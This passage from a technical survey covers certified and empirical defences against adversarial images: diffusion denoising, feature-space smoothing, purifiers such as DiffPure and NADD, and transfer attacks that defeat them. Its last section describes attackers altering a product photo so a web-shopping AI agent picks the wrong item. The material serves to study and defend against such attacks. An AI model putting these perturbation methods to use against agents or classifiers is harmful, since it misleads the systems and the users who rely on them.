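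Running the diffusion model in the usual many small random steps made the classifier less accurate than a single pass. The many-step images were sharper, but some of the added detail was not in the original and sometimes belonged to a different class. A single pass gave a blurrier but more faithful image. The added randomness may be the cause, since a non-random method with 18 steps did better than one pass, raising accuracy from 35.8% to 53.8% with a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 and σ = 1. However, this method needed 35 runs of the network for each copy, a serious drawback when a certificate takes thousands of copies.

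Even a single pass is slow with networks this large. At the reported 825 CIFAR-10 images per second, 100,000 copies take two minutes. At the reported 1.5 seconds per ImageNet photograph, 10,000 copies would take about four hours on one processor.

Later work has tried to limit the harm from invented detail. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) uses the classifier's confidence to spot denoised images that have lost their original content, then fine-tunes the classifier on the rest. It reports the best certified accuracy of any denoised smoothing method at every L2 radius tested. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) uses a text-to-image diffusion model as the denoiser, so the defender needs no training images.

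### Certifying features instead of answers

Voting works when there are only a few possible answers, but a model that writes a paragraph about a photograph may never give the same answer twice. In *Feature-Space Smoothing*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) therefore certify the output of the model's image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called features. They average the features over many noisy copies of the picture and guarantee that an attack can't turn the average too far from the clean features.

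They measure this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Let c be the average similarity between the features of noisy copies and those of the clean image, and let S = (1 + c)/2. For any change of L2 length up to ε, the similarity between the attacked average and the clean features is at least

2·Φ( Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ ) − 1

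provided Φ⁻¹(S) is greater than ε/σ. If σ is 0.25 and c is 0.9, for example, the similarity stays above 0.5 for every change shorter than about 0.24.

As with ordinary smoothing, the strength of the guarantee is limited by how well the encoder handles noise. Xia and colleagues improve the handling of noise without changing the encoder, by adding a small denoiser before it and a small network after it that adjusts the features.

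For tasks that choose an answer by cosine similarity, such as matching a picture to a caption, the bound can be used to certify the answer. It can't certify free-form text, because the proof doesn't limit how much a language model's reply may change when the similarity falls to 0.5. Xia and colleagues also measured better performance for such models under strong white-box attacks, but this improvement is not certified.

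### Diffusion purification without a certificate

Most work on diffusion models as a defence does not prove robustness. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds a moderate amount of noise to an image and then removes it in many small steps, as AudioPure does for speech.

Nie and colleagues proved that attacked and clean images become harder to tell apart as the noise increases. However, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) point out in *NADD* that this doesn't guarantee that the purified image belongs to the right class. With too much noise, purification can turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another.

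Three features make such a system awkward to attack, though they don't show that adversarial examples are rare. Computing exact gradients through a hundred or more denoising steps can use more memory than a graphics processor has. The random noise forces the attacker to average gradients over several runs. BPDA is also poorly suited to these systems, as it was to the vocoder, because a diffusion model noticeably alters even clean images.

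Attackers have since overcome these obstacles. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) reports that stronger adaptive attacks evade diffusion purification. According to *Keep It Real*, Lee and Kim defeated DiffPure in 2023 and proposed an improved purifier, but tested it only with the same attack, not one designed for the new purifier.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, avoided the memory problem by running PGD through a substitute diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps. They averaged gradients over five random draws, then tested the resulting images on other purifiers, which they had not queried when making the images. All the systems used the same ResNet-50 classifier, which the attacker knew. The L∞ budget was 4 on the 0-to-255 scale.

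| Purifier | Errors without an attack | Errors, PGD on the classifier alone | Errors, BPDA with averaging | Errors, attack through the stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 13.0% | 31.4% | 77.6% | 94.2% |
| JPEG | 10.6% | 19.4% | 54.2% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 4.8% | 6.0% | 15.8% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6% | 5.0% | 15.8% | 58.0% |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 4.4% | 6.0% | 22.6% | 69.6% |
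| SSNI | 2.2% | 6.2% | 64.0% | 91.2% |

The last four purifiers use diffusion models. DiffPure made barely more errors under the defence-blind attack than on clean images, but the attack through the stand-in raised its error rate to 63.6%. This was a grey-box attack of the kind that beat MagNet, except that the attacker didn't have to copy the right purifier. The choice of stand-in still mattered, because examples made through a mean filter gave DiffPure an error rate of only 7.4%.

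Wang and colleagues also examined what the purifiers do to an image by randomly raising or lowering each value by 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, purifying several such versions and comparing the outputs. If a purifier restored the original, its output would hardly change, but this happened at relatively few places. More often, the output shifted in the same direction whether the input value had gone up or down, so the purifier had smoothed the change into something else instead of reversing it.

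This result weakens the simple geometric account in which a denoiser moves an attacked image back to the original. However, the test used random changes, and a purifier might treat an attacker's changes differently.

### More noise and more realistic detail

Since much of the protection comes from the noise, NADD adds more of it than earlier purifiers, both before and during denoising. A correction step keeps the result within a ring around the submitted image, far enough away to remove the attack but close enough to preserve the subject. Nguyen and colleagues report 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at an L∞ budget of 4, about two percentage points above the previous best purifier. NADD takes 1.08 seconds per photograph, compared with 4.13 for DiffPure and 46.98 for the strongest version of Lee and Kim's purifier.

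Nguyen and colleagues call this a record for adversarial training too, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues had reported 56.12% for an adversarially trained classifier against the same attack and budget, so the record can hold only among some types of classifier. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that extra noise helps by misdirecting attacks that rely on estimates from the diffusion model. If so, an attacker with better estimates could remove part of the gain.

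Realistic detail may also help. *Keep It Real* tested image-compression networks, which are autoencoders that discard some of an image and rebuild it. One network, MRIC, can produce either plainer images or more realistic ones with invented texture. Under adaptive attacks at a budget of 4, a ResNet classifier scored 26.68% with the plainer setting and 39.00% with the realistic one. At a budget of 16, the scores were only 2.90% and 6.40%.

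The authors conclude that gradient masking doesn't explain the difference, but most of their attacks used only ten steps. In the certification experiments of Carlini and colleagues, invented detail had reduced accuracy, but the noise there was much heavier and hid more of the original image.

### Purifying the web pages that AI agents read

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested purification on AI agents that act on images. Their agent received a picture of a web-shop page with five products and had to choose the requested one. To make the agent choose a wrong product, the attacker altered the pixel values in that product's photograph by up to 64 on the 0-to-255 scale. These changes are visible, but people could still recognise the products.

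Diffusion purifiers normally shrink an image to 256 by 256 pixels, which makes small text unreadable. On a set of questions about text in photographs, shrinking the image for the Divide-and-Conquer purifier lowered accuracy by 35.7 percentage points. Purifying overlapping tiles at full size and voting over 20 random runs lowered it by 4.0 points.

The next table shows results on 60 attacked web-shop pages. Lin and colleagues call the first attack "grey-box", but the attacker doesn't know about the defence, so the attack is defence-blind. In the second attack, the attacker optimises through the defence on the page itself.

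| Defence | Accuracy lost on clean pages | Accuracy, defence-blind attack | Accuracy, attack through the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Gaussian noise alone | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion, one fixed noise level | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, four steps | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

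Here, unlike in the AudioPure experiments, denoising clearly improved on noise alone, which did far worse than the diffusion purifiers for a similar loss of clean accuracy. Divide-and-Conquer also tries to find the important parts of an image and add extra noise there, but removing that feature made no clear difference to its defence-blind score. Raising the noise over the rest of the image improved accuracy against the informed attacker by 23 points.

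The scores against informed attackers are upper bounds, as Lin and colleagues say. On 20 of the pages, they ran the attack for three times as many steps and added a restart. This lowered accuracy by another 15 points for the purifier with one fixed noise level and by 2.5 points for four-step Divide-and-Conquer. They don't report the same check for the version with more noise, which has the highest score.
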